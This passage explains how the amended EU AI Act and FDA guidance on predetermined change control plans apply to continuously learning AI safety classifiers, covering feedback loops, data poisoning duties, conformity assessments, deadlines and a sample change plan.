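The strictest relevant duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that if such a system keeps learning, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and training a classifier only on texts it flagged is a plausible example. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

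After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

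A provider probably couldn't rely on a statement that the classifier "will learn from traffic". The reference to performance suggests that the documents should describe what may change and within what limits. This exception is still current, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced a different paragraph of Article 43.

Most safety classifiers for general chatbots are probably not high-risk systems under the amended Act. The Act defines a "safety component" broadly enough to include part of an AI system that is meant to prevent risks to health and safety. A classifier that blocks instructions for making weapons seems to fit that definition, but it would be high-risk only if it also fell under the Act's rules for certain regulated products or its list of high-risk uses. A classifier inside a medical device or a recruitment system could therefore be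 covered as part of the larger system.

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can get a grace period, but a significant change to their design ends it, which matters to any provider planning a major update.

Providers must also monitor high-risk systems in use. According to a recital on the AI Act Explorer site, this should help them deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning. General-purpose models have separate rules, including the robustness and cybersecurity duties in Article 55, which Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) analyse in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Those duties could affect a classifier indirectly if it is one of the model's safeguards.

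Another rule may matter sooner, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this but could foreseeably do it, its provider needs reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The regulation lists prompt guardrails and content classification among the possible safeguards. A provider might struggle to meet this duty if it never updated a guardrail that people had learned to get around. The rule doesn't require the classifier to learn from live traffic, though, and releasing a tested update could be enough.

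### A precedent from medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical devices that use AI. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise future changes as part of its first marketing application. It can then make those changes without submitting a new application.

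Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA published the guidance in December 2024, and the National Law Review dates the latest version to 18 August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance drops "machine learning" from its title to cover AI-enabled software more broadly, but otherwise stays close to the draft.

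The guidance doesn't apply to a chatbot's safety classifier unless the classifier is part of a medical device, but a developer could still use the same format. A plan might allow weekly retraining on up to 1,000 reviewed examples and let the threshold move between 0.45 and 0.55, provided each candidate passes the tests in the table. A new category of harm or a different base model would need separate approval. The plan would also need limits on each source of data, because some people who supply the classifier's training examples want it to fail.
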